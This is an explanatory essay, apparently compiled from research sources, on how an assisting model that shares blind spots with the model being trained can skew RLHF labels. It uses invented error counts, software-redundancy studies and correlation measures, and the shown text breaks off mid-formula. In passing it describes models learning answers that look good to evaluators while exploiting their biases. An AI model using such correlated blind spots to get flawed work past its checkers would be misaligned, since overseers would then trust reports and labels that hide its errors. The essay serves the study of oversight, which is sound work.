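# Correlated blind spots between an assisting model and the model being trained

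## How a model's help enters its own training labels

Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. First, a model learns to continue text from the web, books and computer code. Then the developer records judgments of the model's answers, called labels, and adjusts the model towards the answers that were rated well. The people who give these judgments are labellers, and some get help from another model that points out flaws, proposes a verdict or shows a score.

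The *trained model* produces the answers being labelled and then learns from the labels. The *assistant* is the model that helps the labeller, and an *assisted label* is a judgment a person makes after seeing the assistant's output. The assistant may be the trained model itself, running under a different instruction, or a related model, such as an earlier version from the same developer. A *blind spot* is a kind of error that a model makes repeatedly and does not flag even when asked to check.

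Labellers depend on the assistant most for the errors they would not find alone. But an assistant that is the trained model, or closely resembles it, tends to miss the errors that the trained model cannot recognise in itself. The worry is that the labels will then correct errors the model could already recognise, while leaving the others in place or even rewarding them. This could happen even with an honest assistant, if it has the same blind spots as the trained model.

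### From a comparison to a changed model

Suppose a news article reports that a town closed a bridge in March 2019 and reopened it in May 2021. A developer has the model write two summaries of the article. Summary A is clumsy but has both dates right, while Summary B reads well but puts the reopening in March 2021. A labeller reads the article and both summaries, then picks the summary she thinks is better. If she picks B, the data set gains an entry that ranks B above A for this article but doesn't include her reason. Nobody who uses the entry later can tell whether she noticed the wrong date and chose B anyway or missed the error.

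*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on the role of labellers, describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank a model's outputs by some criteria. The developer uses the rankings to create a *reward model*, a second model that can score any output, including those no person has read. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model's parameters to make it more likely to produce high-scoring text.

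The step from rankings to scores usually runs through a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use it to fit a family of eight reward models. If the reward model gives the summaries the scores r(A) and r(B), the formula turns the gap between them into a probability that a labeller prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

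If two summaries have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring summary's probability to about 0.73. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A label of "B over A" raises B's score and lowers A's. Because the reward model scores summaries by features of their text, the scores of other smooth summaries rise along with B's.

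One wrong label among many thousands does little harm, but a consistent pattern of errors is more harmful. If labellers keep choosing the smooth summary with the wrong date, the reward model won't learn to score wrong dates lower, and training with it won't push the model to get them right. Some methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* extends almost all of its analysis to DPO. The difference matters little here too, because a wrong preference reaches the trained model either way.

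Not all training depends on judgments like these. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, and developers tend to use such checks where they can. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Arcee, describes using automatic checks for tasks that allow them and a learned reward model for prompts without a clear reference answer. The argument about blind spots applies to the prompts scored by the reward model, and to whatever the automatic checks don't cover in the other tasks.

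### Three forms of help

An assisting model may help the labeller in one of three ways. It may write a *critique*, which describes a flaw, for example that summary B dates the reopening to March 2021 while the article gives May. She can confirm this in a few seconds. The model may instead offer a *suggested label*, such as "A is better", without reasons, and she accepts or overrules it. Or it may display a *score*, such as an 85 per cent chance that B contains an error and a 10 per cent chance that A does.

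Suppose instead that the assistant overlooks the date. Its critique will concern something else, perhaps that A repeats a word. It will suggest B as the label and score B as probably free of errors. The critique won't prompt her to check the date, though she may still do so. The suggested label and the score do more harm, because they count as evidence for the wrong summary.

One model can produce both critiques and scores. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. These critiques helped labellers find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The same models also answered "yes" or "no" to whether a given answer contains flaws. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

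In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind computed confidence differently. They built a fact-checking model with access to a search engine, ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format, and used the share of remaining runs that agreed with the majority verdict as the model's confidence. This number tracked accuracy fairly well on their data. But it measures how often the model agrees with itself, so a mistake that the model repeats in every run would receive the highest confidence.

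The same experiment gives the best comparison of the forms of help. Paid raters judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and separate groups saw different parts of the assistant's output. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right 60.5 per cent of the time. Where the assistant was right, unaided raters were accurate 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 79.3 per cent for raters who saw only its search results and the passages it picked as evidence, and 86 per cent for raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts. Where the assistant was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided raters, while those who saw only the search results and evidence did no worse (64.0 against 61.5 per cent, a difference within chance).

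The form of help affects how many of the assistant's errors end up in the labels, and a verdict with an argument attached passes on the most. Evidence alone is safer, but the assistant still chooses it. If the assistant doesn't look up a date, for example, the labeller gets no passage about it. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and the fullest display, which included verdicts and confidence, lowered it.

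### Why use a model, and why this one

Labellers need help because many answers are too hard to judge unaided. A labeller who gets 40 minutes for a long program cannot trace every path through it, and one without medical training cannot tell a sound dosage from one that is merely plausible. Saunders and colleagues warn that a model trained on hasty judgments may learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but have flaws that exploit the evaluator's biases. They argue for assistance on the assumption that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. This is true of the bridge, where the labeller only needs to glance at the article, but less obviously true of a claim about a drug.

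Jain and colleagues tested ordinary raters on a fairly modest task, judging the factual accuracy of single sentences. Across all 1,918 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time, a majority vote among several raters 80.6 per cent, and the fact-checking model alone 87.7 per cent. The raters came from a general online pool and were not selected for skill at fact-checking, and more careful human raters produced the reference verdicts, so the results do not mean that people cannot do the job. Still, the gap gives a developer who buys labels in bulk a reason to involve a model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) also cites the high cost of trained annotators as a reason for the growing interest in model-supplied preferences.

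A frontier developer might use the trained model or a relative as the assistant because few alternatives are as capable, and a weaker assistant would overlook more. The trained model is also already running on the developer's machines, so the developer only has to give it a second instruction to use it as a critic, rather than train another model or pay an outside supplier.

Several recent papers deliberately use a copy of the model being trained as its judge. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model to reason about sound recordings. A copy with the same weights compares each line of reasoning with the others the model produced for the same question, and the average result becomes a reward. The final answer is rewarded separately, so the copy's judgments determine only part of the total reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar scheme to programming agents. After the automatic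 tests have run, the same model ranks attempts that had the same test result. The judging copy sees a reference solution that the acting copy never saw, so it can notice errors that the model could not have noticed while it worked.

*DRACO* (2026) compares the two options for agents that carry out long tasks. Its usual judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the trained model is Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The paper tracks the dollar cost of calls to the judge during training and includes a variant in which the trained model scores its own work. Over 1,024 attempts, the trained model wrote 3.8 grading criteria per attempt, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.4. Most of its criteria resembled something on GPT-5.4's list, but it missed most of what GPT-5.4 had written. This result is consistent with the argument but is weak evidence for it, because two competent graders will always choose somewhat different checks,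 and Qwen3.6-27B may write shorter lists because it is the less capable model, regardless of whose work it grades.

Saunders and colleagues had a more principled reason to combine the roles. They trained one model both to answer and to critique, so that neither role would be more capable than the other. Any mistake that the model "knows about" when it answers should then also be available to it when it critiques. The design guards against a model hiding mistakes it recognizes, but offers no protection against the unrecognized mistakes that are the concern here.

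### Labels with a person and labels without

A model can help with labelling in two ways. It can show its output to a person, who then decides, or it can compare the answers itself and have its choice go into the training data without any human decision on that pair. The second method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The argument about shared blind spots applies to both, but a human labeller may catch what the assistant missed, while RLAIF has no further check unless a rule, a test or a second model provides one.

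A "human label" can be made partly with a model's help. Liu and colleagues let their annotators use search engines and leading language models, but forbid them to rely entirely on a model and hold them responsible for the final judgment. To decide whether code is correct, annotators instruct a model to run it and verify the result. The team counts all of this as human annotation. These "gold" labels are used mostly to test the reward model and to guide other models, which produce the "silver" labels that the reward model trains on. A later stage extends the collection to 26 million pairs without human annotation, so judgments that people made partly with a model's help guide a far larger number made by models alone.

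Other developers describe the practice more briefly. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists "leveraging the model itself to assist" as a key focus in preparing fine-tuning data, in reward modelling and in reinforcement learning. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a case where most of the help comes from related models. Google trains a translation model from its Gemma family partly on text that Gemini wrote, then scores the model's output with several reward models, one of which Google adapted from the training of Gemma 3.

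Anthropic has used AI feedback in training since 2023. In its original method, Constitutional AI, the model first critiques and revises its own responses using a list of written principles, and Anthropic then uses AI feedback to evaluate outputs. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude and explained that Claude uses it to rank possible responses. These rankings can serve as preference labels for training later versions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure in a format prescribed by European law, adds that some synthetic training data came from Anthropic models not on the market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) likewise lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. Both summaries cover training material in general, so they establish that related models help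 train these models, but not that those related models label the answers.

People still take part in the process. Anthropic's 2026 post *Teaching Claude why* describes the vast majority of its alignment training at the time of Claude 4 as standard chat-based RLHF data. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, lists preference selection among the tasks of its crowd workers, but the section on those workers does not mention whether a model helps them choose. The developers' own documents are good evidence that labels made by a model alone are in current use. The protocol of Liu and colleagues is the clearest account of assisted labels among these sources, though it comes from a smaller developer.

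## The argument in four premises

A developer that uses a related model as the assistant does not harm its labels by that fact alone. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) includes the danger among the limits of its plan to train models that help people evaluate other models: such help might amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. The argument about shared blind spots describes one way in which this could happen. It has four premises:

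1. The trained model makes some errors that it cannot recognise.
2. An assistant of the same origin misses the same errors.
3. Labellers do not make up for what the assistant misses.
4. Training on the resulting labels keeps those errors in the model or strengthens them.

Premises 1 to 3 together predict skewed labels. Someone can accept this and still doubt premise 4, which is about how those labels affect the model.

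### What fails if a premise is false

Denying premise 1 means holding that all of the trained model's errors are *slips*, errors that it makes but usually flags when asked to check. Help would then leave only a few errors, with no pattern among them, and another round of checking would remove more. Saunders and colleagues note that a model that understood a flaw could perhaps have avoided it, which suggests that self-checks will often fail. But they also note that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, so self-checks may often succeed.

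A model can catch some of its own errors and miss others. In the bridge example, a model might slip and put the reopening in March while summarizing a long article, yet correctly answer "May" when asked only about that date. But if an awkward sentence in the article leads the model to March on every reading, its check will agree with its summary. Premise 1 requires only that some errors persist in this way.

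Premise 2 concerns which errors the assistant misses more than how many. An assistant with the same origin as the trained model might miss many errors but still catch the ones that the trained model cannot recognise, in which case their common origin would do no special harm. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute give the usual reason to expect an overlap. They argue that shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI agents doing safety research more correlated than those of human researchers.

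Some evidence for this comes from models that act as judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for those models' accuracy. This would happen if judges accept errors they would make themselves, but a preference for familiar ways of reasoning could produce the same pattern.

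*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) counts against the simple view that a model must be the worst checker of its own work, but it leaves premise 2 open. It studies pipelines in which a model answers a question, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and a revision follows. Reviewers that were the same model as the answerer had the highest detection rate. But a detection rate counts all errors alike, so a reviewer could have the highest rate by flagging slips and still miss every blind-spot error. Self-review also did not improve the final accuracy. The answer stayed the same after 41 per cent of its rejections, compared with 14 per cent for a cheaper reviewer from another model family, which produced the largest gain.

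Labellers could make premise 3 false by catching what the assistant misses, even if they were no better at checking overall. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, describes a case where human and model gaps seem to differ. Models that judged the notes were selectively bad at noticing omissions. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors. The comparison is only a hint, because the two experiments used different tasks. The physicians also caught only a quarter to a third of each kind of error, far too few to make up for an assistant that misses nearly all errors of one kind.

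The premise also has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the labeller catches as many of the unflagged errors as she would have alone. In the stronger version, she catches fewer because she takes the lack of a flag as a sign that the answer is fine. The argument can start from either version, but the two lead to different conclusions.

Premise 4 fails if training removes errors that the labels overlooked. For example, labels that reward correct dates in easy articles might also make the model more accurate on awkward articles, where no label penalised its errors. The premise also requires the missed errors to form a pattern, since scattered ones do little harm. Saunders and colleagues consider systematic failures to find flaws the more serious problem for their own measurements, and the first three premises describe a systematic failure.

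Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. With an assistant involved, those would be the errors that both the assistant and the labeller miss. Goel and colleagues also found, across 12 pairs of models, that a stronger model gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two differed more. This suggests that a model gains less from training on a near-copy's labels, though that is a milder outcome than keeping an error permanently or making it more often.

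### Two hundred flawed answers

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the premises combine. A trained model has produced 200 flawed answers, of which 100 contain a slip and 100 contain an error from a blind spot. The assistant flags 80 per cent of the slips but only 5 per cent of the blind-spot errors. The labeller accepts every valid flag, and of the errors that come without a flag she catches 30 per cent by herself. An error survives if it gets past both of them. (Half errors are averages over many such batches.)

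Without help, the labeller catches 60 of the 200 errors and misses 140, half of which come from the blind spot. When the assistant helps, it flags 80 slips and she finds 6 of the remaining 20, leaving 14. It flags only 5 of the blind-spot errors and she finds 28.5 of the remaining 95, leaving 66.5. The total missed falls from 140 to 80.5, but the share from the blind spot rises from 50 to 83 per cent.

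Suppose next that the labeller relaxes when the assistant raises no objection, and catches only 10 per cent of the unflagged errors. Then 18 slips and 85.5 blind-spot errors survive. The total of 103.5 is still well below 140, but more blind-spot errors survive than did without help.

| | Slips that survive | Blind-spot errors that survive | Total | Blind-spot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70 | 70 | 140 | 50% |
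| Help; labeller catches 30% of unflagged errors | 14 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 83% |
| Help; labeller catches 10% of unflagged errors | 18 | 85.5 | 103.5 | 83% |
| Help; labeller catches no unflagged errors | 20 | 95 | 115 | 83% |

The last row describes both a labeller who adds nothing of her own and a model that labels without any person. Even in that case, fewer errors survive than when the labeller works alone, so on these numbers a developer who looks only at the total will always conclude that the model's help works.

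A short formula covers every row. If the assistant flags a share f of some kind of error, and the labeller catches a share c of what it leaves, then

survivors = errors × (1 − f) × (1 − c)

The blind-spot share is the same in all three rows with help because the labeller's rate c applies equally to slips and blind-spot errors. The share therefore depends only on the errors the assistant leaves unflagged, which are 95 blind-spot errors and 20 slips. A labeller can change it only if she is better at catching one kind of error than the other.

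In the invented example, the labeller goes from finding 30 per cent of errors to finding 48 per cent, even in the version where she relaxes. These totals are not far from what some experiments found. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Labellers found the intended flaw 27 per cent of the time without help and 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023) reports that a majority of three raters detected 60 per cent of issues without help and 77 per cent with it. Both results are good evidence that help can reduce the total number of missed errors, but neither separates slips from blind-spot errors. People also wrote the misleading summaries in the Saunders study, so a model's own blind spot had no part in creating those flaws.

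Two assumptions in the example are questionable. Labellers do not accept every valid flag, and in the experiment by Jain and colleagues some raters still made mistakes after seeing a correct verdict. If labellers ignore some valid flags, more slips survive and the mix shifts less. The drop from 30 to 10 per cent is also only one possibility. In the climate study, raters who had worked with assistance before did better even when they no longer had it, which suggests that help can train people as well as make them complacent.

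### Three claims of different strength

People who worry about shared blind spots may have any of three claims in mind, and the example supports them to different degrees.

The most modest claim is that help changes the mix of remaining errors. This requires only that the assistant flag slips more often than blind-spot errors and that the labeller not cancel the difference. She need not become less careful. In the version where her own catch rate stays at 30 per cent, the number of remaining blind-spot errors falls from 70 to 66.5, but the mix still changes sharply because so many slips have been removed.

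*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes an extreme case of the same effect. A model lists the answers that a grader should accept, and reviewers then challenge the entries. The reviewers can remove wrong entries, but nobody adds acceptable answers that the list lacks, so those answers stay missing however many rounds follow. In a production system that the paper examines, wrong entries became rarer with each round while omissions persisted. An assistant that flags 5 per cent of blind-spot errors is less one-sided than this, but using it repeatedly would push the labels in the same direction.

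Even with a changed mix of errors, labels with 80.5 surviving errors are better by any ordinary standard than labels with 140, unless the blind-spot errors are more harmful. The mix matters mainly for what the developer does next. More help from the same assistant will make little further difference, and the falling total may lead the developer to underestimate the remaining problem.

For help to increase the number of blind-spot errors that the labels miss, the labeller must also become less vigilant. In the example, she catches 30 per cent of these errors when working alone, leaving 70. With the assistant, more than 70 survive if she catches less than about 26 per cent of the errors it doesn't flag. This small drop is enough because the assistant flags so few blind-spot errors. If it flagged 20 per cent of them, her rate would have to fall below 12.5 per cent. If it flagged 30 per cent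 or more, the number missed could not rise, however complacent she became. So help can increase the number only where the assistant catches fewer blind-spot errors than the labeller would alone.

Real raters have shown a similar pattern, making fewer errors overall with a model's help but more of the errors that the model itself makes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on 3,957 safety-related items and took the most common answer among three raters. With help from Google's Gemini, the raters' accuracy over all items rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but on the items that Gemini got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Combined with Gemini's own error rate, these figures imply that raters and model were both wrong on about 23 per cent of all items without help and about 29 per cent with it.

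When raters had help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, their accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong fell by a similar amount, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. The study compares conditions but does not establish that the help caused the differences. It also only partly matches the case of the invented labeller who relaxes when she sees no objection, because these assistants mostly showed the raters proposed answers, and some raters may have followed bad advice.

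The strongest claim is that the labels reward blind-spot errors. Shi and colleagues also warn that if help leads people to reproduce a model's errors, feedback that people have reviewed may still reward incorrect or unsafe behaviour. But the 200-error example cannot establish this claim, whatever numbers one uses, because it shows only that surviving errors go unpenalised. The labels reward an error only if answers with it are rated higher than answers without it, and the example includes no correct answers for comparison.

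### Silence and false criticism

In the pair of summaries about the bridge, A gives the correct reopening date, May 2021, and B gives March. An assistant with a blind spot for this date can go wrong in two ways. It may not mention the date, in which case the labeller decides on other grounds unless she notices the error herself. Or it may object to A because it misreads the article as saying that the bridge reopened in March. An objection to something correct is a *false criticism*. If the labeller accepts it, she rejects A for giving the correct date.

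The error goes uncorrected if the assisting model doesn't point it out. The label may still favour B because B reads better, but it would have done so even if B had given the correct month. Over many pairs, such labels favour wrong dates only if those dates tend to occur in answers that labellers prefer for other reasons, which can happen. Only false criticism strictly confirms the mistake, because the label then counts against the correct date itself.

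In another invented example, a labeller compares 100 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair contains a blind-spot error, and the two are otherwise equally good. The assistant never mentions the error. The labeller notices it in 10 pairs and picks the correct answer. In the other 90 she has nothing to go on, so she picks each answer about half the time. The correct answer wins about 55 comparisons and the flawed one about 45, so the labels are poor but still slightly favour the correct answer.

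Suppose the assistant also falsely criticises the correct answer in 40 of the pairs, and the labeller accepts the objection in 30 of them. In the other 10 she looks it up, finds that it is wrong and picks the correct answer. In the 60 pairs without an objection she does as before, noticing 6 errors and splitting the remaining 54 evenly. The flawed answer now wins 57 comparisons and the correct one 43. The labels favour the flawed answer whenever she accepts more than 23 of the 40 false criticisms. If the assistant only stayed silent about errors, and the answers did not differ in style, the flawed answers could at best tie.

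Unlike silence, a false criticism gives the labeller something to check. If the assisting model objects to "May 2021", she can look at the article and see that May is right. Other objections are harder to settle. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their work that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

The researchers tested whether the model's help led labellers to write more invalid critiques. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged the critiques, and accepted 71 per cent of those written with help and 73 per cent of those written without it. They therefore rejected more than a quarter in both groups, but help did not noticeably reduce the share of valid critiques. An invalid critique from an assistant confirms a blind spot only when it rests on the same mistake that the trained model makes.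 Other invalid critiques, such as a mistaken complaint that a summary is too long, add noise to the labels.

The way a developer asks for help affects how often an assistant makes a false criticism when it would otherwise have said nothing. An assistant that must object to something will object to correct answers too. Saunders and colleagues had their model critique every answer, including perfect ones, and pointed out that a developer could use its separate score for whether an answer has flaws to decide when to ask for a critique. An assistant that suggests labels has even less room to stay silent, because it has to name a winner. The labeller sees the same vote for B whether the assistant overlooked the date or counted May as an error.

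## What it means for two checkers to fail together

In the example of the 200 flawed answers, the labeller's catch rate applied only to errors that the assistant had left unflagged. A developer may not know that rate, but only how often the assistant misses an error and how often a labeller working alone misses one. Multiplying these two miss rates gives the share of errors that get past both only if the misses are *independent*, meaning the labeller is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the assistant has missed it. If each misses 20 per cent and the misses are independent, 4 per cent of errors get past both.

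*Error correlation* is the degree to which two checkers fail on the same items more often than their separate error rates imply. A common measure is the phi coefficient, φ, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the checkers tend to miss the same errors, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. If the assistant's miss rate is a and the labeller's unaided miss rate is h, then

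joint miss rate = ah + φ√(a(1 − a)h(1 − h))

With a = h = 0.2, the square root equals 0.16. A correlation of φ = 0.4 therefore adds 0.064 to the 0.04 that independence predicts, so both checkers miss 10.4 per cent of errors. The labeller misses 20 per cent of all errors but 52 per cent of those the assistant missed (0.104 divided by 0.2). These figures assume she works as carefully as she would alone.

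The correlation φ can be low even when the overlap is complete. Suppose the assistant misses half of all errors, the labeller misses a tenth, and the assistant misses every error that the labeller misses. Then φ is only 0.33, the highest value possible with those miss rates.

### Why working separately is not enough

Two checkers can fail together without any contact or shared training. Researchers studied this problem in the 1980s for software in aircraft and other critical systems. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a majority vote among the programs decides the output. Its advocates hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, showed why the programs may still fail together.

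Their model starts with a population of programmers who could write the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program would fail on it, so θ measures the input's difficulty. Someone then picks two programmers at random, and neither influences the other. On input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

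E[θ] is the average difficulty and Var(θ) is its variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The variance is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to two coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of 25.

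The same reasoning applies to checkers, with errors in place of inputs. Suppose that half of the errors are slips, which each checker misses 20 per cent of the time, and half come from a blind spot, which each checker misses 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the checkers' misses are independent within each type of error. Each checker then misses 57.5 per cent of all errors. If their misses were also independent overall, both would miss 0.575², or 33.1 per cent. Instead, both miss 4 per cent of the slips and 90.25 per cent of the blind-spot errors, an average of 47.1 per cent. Of 200 flawed answers, about 94 get past both checkers, and about 90 of those contain a blind-spot error.

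The correlation over all errors in this example is 0.58, but it is zero within each kind of error. The overall correlation arises because a miss by the first checker makes it more likely that the error is of the hard kind. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe such cases, because the chance of a joint failure varies from input to input.

The problem remains even when failure rates are low. In one illustration, a program fails on an average of two inputs in 10,000, and no more than a tenth of the programmers get any given input wrong. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. They made up the difficulty values because they had almost no data on real ones. They also showed that when more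 than half of the programmers get an input wrong, adding programs makes the majority vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

### When the two checkers use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programmers from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the programs come from different development methods, so that an input might be hard for one method and easy for the other. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the variance becomes a covariance:

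P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the second checker in the example had the opposite strengths, missing 95 per cent of slips and 20 per cent of blind-spot errors, its overall miss rate would still be 57.5 per cent, but only 19 per cent of errors would get past both.

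The mathematics also covers two people searching one program for faults, which is closer to labelling because both check the same piece of work. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied it to data from an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight faults planted in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. The analysis used results from 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested how it behaved.

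In the second program, readers missed 44 per cent of the faults on average and testers missed 49 per cent, but they missed different ones. One fault escaped 94 per cent of testers and only 15 per cent of readers, while another escaped 78 per cent of readers and 28 per cent of testers. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that different pairs would miss:

| Pair | First program | Second program |
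|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One reader and one tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did better on the second program than would be expected if the two checkers' misses were independent, and slightly worse on the first. On both programs it did better than two people using the same method. A second checker can therefore add more than a repeat of the first, even if their misses are positively correlated. The evidence is limited because the team calculated the pairs' results from individual scores and had only sixteen faults.

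### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports what is probably the best-known test of independence in software. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, but they could consult any reference books.

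Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 such inputs if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The gap is far too large to be chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for this problem.

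In one extreme case, a program from Irvine failed on all 323 inputs on which a program from Virginia failed. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would share less than one failure on average. The Virginia program failed on only 35 per cent of the inputs on which the Irvine program failed. The overlap therefore depends on which program one starts from, but the correlation is 0.59 in either direction.

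Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no fault in the specification that would explain these errors.

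Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They argued that the task was too small, the testing was inadequate and the programmers had not followed the method properly. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process with requirements for diversity, communication protocols and rules that isolate the teams from one another. His group also pointed to its own experiment with six programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults that it removed before accepting those programs, only one pair was identical.

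In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that they had followed the method as Avizienis himself had published it, and that some of their programmers worked 3,000 miles apart. They also objected to counting identical faults as a test of independence, because two different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input. A later NASA study of 20 programs, which used a process close to the one the critics recommended, also found that failures were not independent.

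The reply is one side's account, but its point about identical faults holds regardless of who was right about the method. That point also matters for labelling, because an assistant can miss an error without sharing the misconception that caused it. For example, it might never check that part of the answer.

Adding programs can still improve reliability when their failures are correlated. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on about 70 inputs per 100,000 on average, while groups of three using a majority vote failed on about 4. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded that programs can't be assumed to fail independently. They considered it clear that using diverse programs improves reliability, but noted that there was no agreement about how much.

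### Measures of shared error in language models

Researchers usually compare language models by giving them the same multiple-choice questions and checking how much their answers overlap. Suppose a trained model and an assistant answer the same 100 four-option questions. The trained model gets 20 wrong and the assistant 40. They are both wrong on 15 questions, and on 12 of those they choose the same wrong option.

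One measure is *error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues used in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Goel and colleagues give its formula as

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. In the example, both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15, so c_obs is 0.70. The expected share is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, which gives k = 0.32. If two models are equally accurate, k equals φ. Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gives, so it would still be 0.32 if they never chose the same wrong option.

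*Agreement when both are wrong* does take this into account. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models give the same answer to questions they both got wrong. In the example, the wrong answers match on 12 of 15 questions, or 80 per cent. If the models picked among the three wrong options at random, their answers would match a third of the time. But this measure ignores how often both models are wrong, so 80 per cent could come from 15 shared errors or from 5.

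A baseline of one third is also too low if one wrong option is especially tempting. Suppose 80 per cent of wrong answers go to one option and 10 per cent to each of the other two. When both are wrong, two models with nothing else in common would then match 66 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). This resembles the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, with a tempting answer in place of a difficult input.

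Goel and colleagues introduced *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), which also uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

CAPA = (o − e) / (1 − e)

The observed agreement, o, is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. For one question, this is the sum over the options of p₁ × p₂, the probabilities that the two models give to that option, and o is the average over all questions. The expected agreement is

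e = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

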